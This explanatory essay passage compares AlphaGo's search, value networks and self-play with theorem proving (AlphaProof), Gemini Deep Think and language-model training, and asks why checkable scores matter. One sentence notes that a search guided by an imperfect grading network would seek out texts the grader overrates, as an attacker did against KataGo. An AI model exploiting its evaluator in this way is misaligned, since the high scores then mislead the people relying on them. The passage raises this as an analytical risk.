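The proof checker does for a proof search what the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. It works out what remains to be proved after each step, rejects invalid steps and confirms when the proof is complete. The search can therefore try a step and go back if the remaining statements look hopeless. The opponent in Go also has a weak parallel here. When a step leaves two statements to prove, the proof needs both, so the step is only as good as the harder of the two, much as a Go move is only as good as its outcome against the best reply.

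Theorem proving lacks Go's other advantages. It has no grid and no fixed list of moves, because a step may introduce any formula, which is presumably why AlphaProof needs a language model to suggest steps. The lack of an opponent is a bigger difference, because a beginner who attempts only hard theorems learns nothing, as in the puzzle with one winning sequence in ten billion. A program can avoid this only if it has problems at many levels of difficulty, so that it can always solve some of them. In his account, Hassabis doesn't explain how AlphaProof dealt with this, although it is probably the part of the method that had to change most.

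AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a DeepMind system for geometry, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and were the first AI systems to reach a medal standard there. This is the best evidence that AlphaGo's methods can work outside games, because the problems were new and had no opponent or board. It is less clear how much each part of the method contributed, because the two systems achieved the result together and Hassabis reports no test of AlphaProof without its search, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network was rated on its own.

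A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. A person or another program must first translate the question into that statement, and the checker cannot confirm that the translation matches what the person meant.

### What Deep Think shares with AlphaGo

Hassabis also connects AlphaGo to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. An advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad "using an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and he says the latest Gemini models use some techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

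Hassabis doesn't name the techniques. The phrase could mean a search tree over steps of an argument, a value network that judges unfinished solutions, learning by trial and error from checked answers, or only the general idea of spending more computation on a hard question. A search tree with a value network would be strong evidence that AlphaGo's design carries over to ordinary language, but trial and error alone would not, since it is much older than AlphaGo. For AlphaProof, he does name the algorithms taken from AlphaZero. The Deep Think result shows that Gemini became very good at Olympiad problems, but it doesn't yet show what made AlphaGo strong.

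Some of Hassabis's other examples are less closely connected to AlphaGo. He presents predicting the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold 2 does, as the first scientific problem DeepMind took on after AlphaGo. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures already determined by experiment, so its success is little evidence for self-play or tree search. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches computer code for better algorithms, is closer to AlphaGo. It found a new way to multiply matrices. A computer can test such a method by running it, so AlphaEvolve has something like a game score.

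### Why language is harder than Go

Developers also train language models by trial and error, but they face a difficulty that AlphaGo Zero's search avoided. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. When it reaches the right final answer to a mathematics problem, the simplest kind of training makes every token of that solution a little more likely. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Eric Jang describes the difficulty as having to figure out which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer.

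If one wrong sign halfway through a 100,000-token solution makes the answer wrong, the training discourages the 50,000 correct tokens before it as strongly as the error itself. This kind of language-model training is therefore more like AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage than AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

Tree search is hard to add to a language model partly because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^500,000 possible texts of 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly 10^360 sequences of moves in Go. A good policy network would let the search ignore most of them, as it did in Go, but the search would still take a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, or 240,000 for a game of 150 moves. Running as many for every token of a 100,000-token answer would take 160 million simulations.

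A search could instead treat each line of reasoning as one move, which would make the tree much smaller. But the program would then have no clear list of moves, since there are countless ways to write the next line.

AlphaGo's search requires knowing what position each move leads to. A language model generating text knows this exactly, because each new token is added to the end of the existing text, so it doesn't need a learned model of the rules like MuZero's. When it acts in the world, for example by sending an email, it can't look ahead perfectly because the next position depends on how someone replies.

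The program lacks a reliable value for an unfinished text. AlphaGo Zero's network could learn its values from millions of finished games, and a proof checker can eventually supply results of the same quality for half-written proofs. A half-written essay or business plan may never have a final result that everyone accepts, and a second network that grades the text can make mistakes. A search would then look for texts that the grader overrates, just as the attacker on KataGo learned to reach positions that KataGo overrated.

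Self-play is hard to apply to language models because most uses of language aren't contests. Two copies of a model can play a game that has a winner. They could also debate each other, but someone would then have to decide who won.

### Problems without a score

Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) is more optimistic. It treats the history of computer Go as a guide to other hard problems, including language-model agents, theorem proving, robotics and self-driving cars. It argues that these problems all have a huge number of possible solutions and are somewhat loosely defined, and that Go is difficult in many of the same ways.

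The comparison holds for size but is weaker for fuzziness. It is hard to say who stands better at move 60 of a Go game, but every game finishes with a winner that a few lines of code can identify. Theorem proving also has an exact test of success. A robot that tidies a kitchen doesn't, unless someone first decides what counts as tidy and finds a way to measure it.

Some problems on the essay's list should therefore be harder for AlphaGo's methods than others. Where a computer can check the result quickly, as with proofs and algorithms, the main difficulties are the lack of an opponent and the size of the search. AlphaProof shows that DeepMind could at least partly overcome these serious difficulties. Where checking is slow or a matter of opinion, the training loop has nothing reliable to learn from, however good its search.

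DeepMind's AI co-scientist shows how long it can take to check an answer outside Go. Its agents debate scientific ideas, and Hassabis writes that it builds on the search and reasoning principles that AlphaGo pioneered. In a test at Imperial College London, it went through decades of literature and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had spent years developing and confirming in experiments. The confirmation came from the researchers' experiments, not from the system. AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run used 4.9 million game results, each of which took about a minute to produce. A system that had to wait years for each result could not learn that way and would have to rely on judgement acquired elsewhere.

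Hassabis says a truly general AI should be able to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, a harder test than finding a new strategy in Go, as AlphaGo did with move 37. A program could measure some of the qualities such a game needs, such as whether stronger players keep beating weaker ones or whether both sides have an equal chance. But there is no automatic score for elegance, and people took centuries of play to find out how deep Go is.
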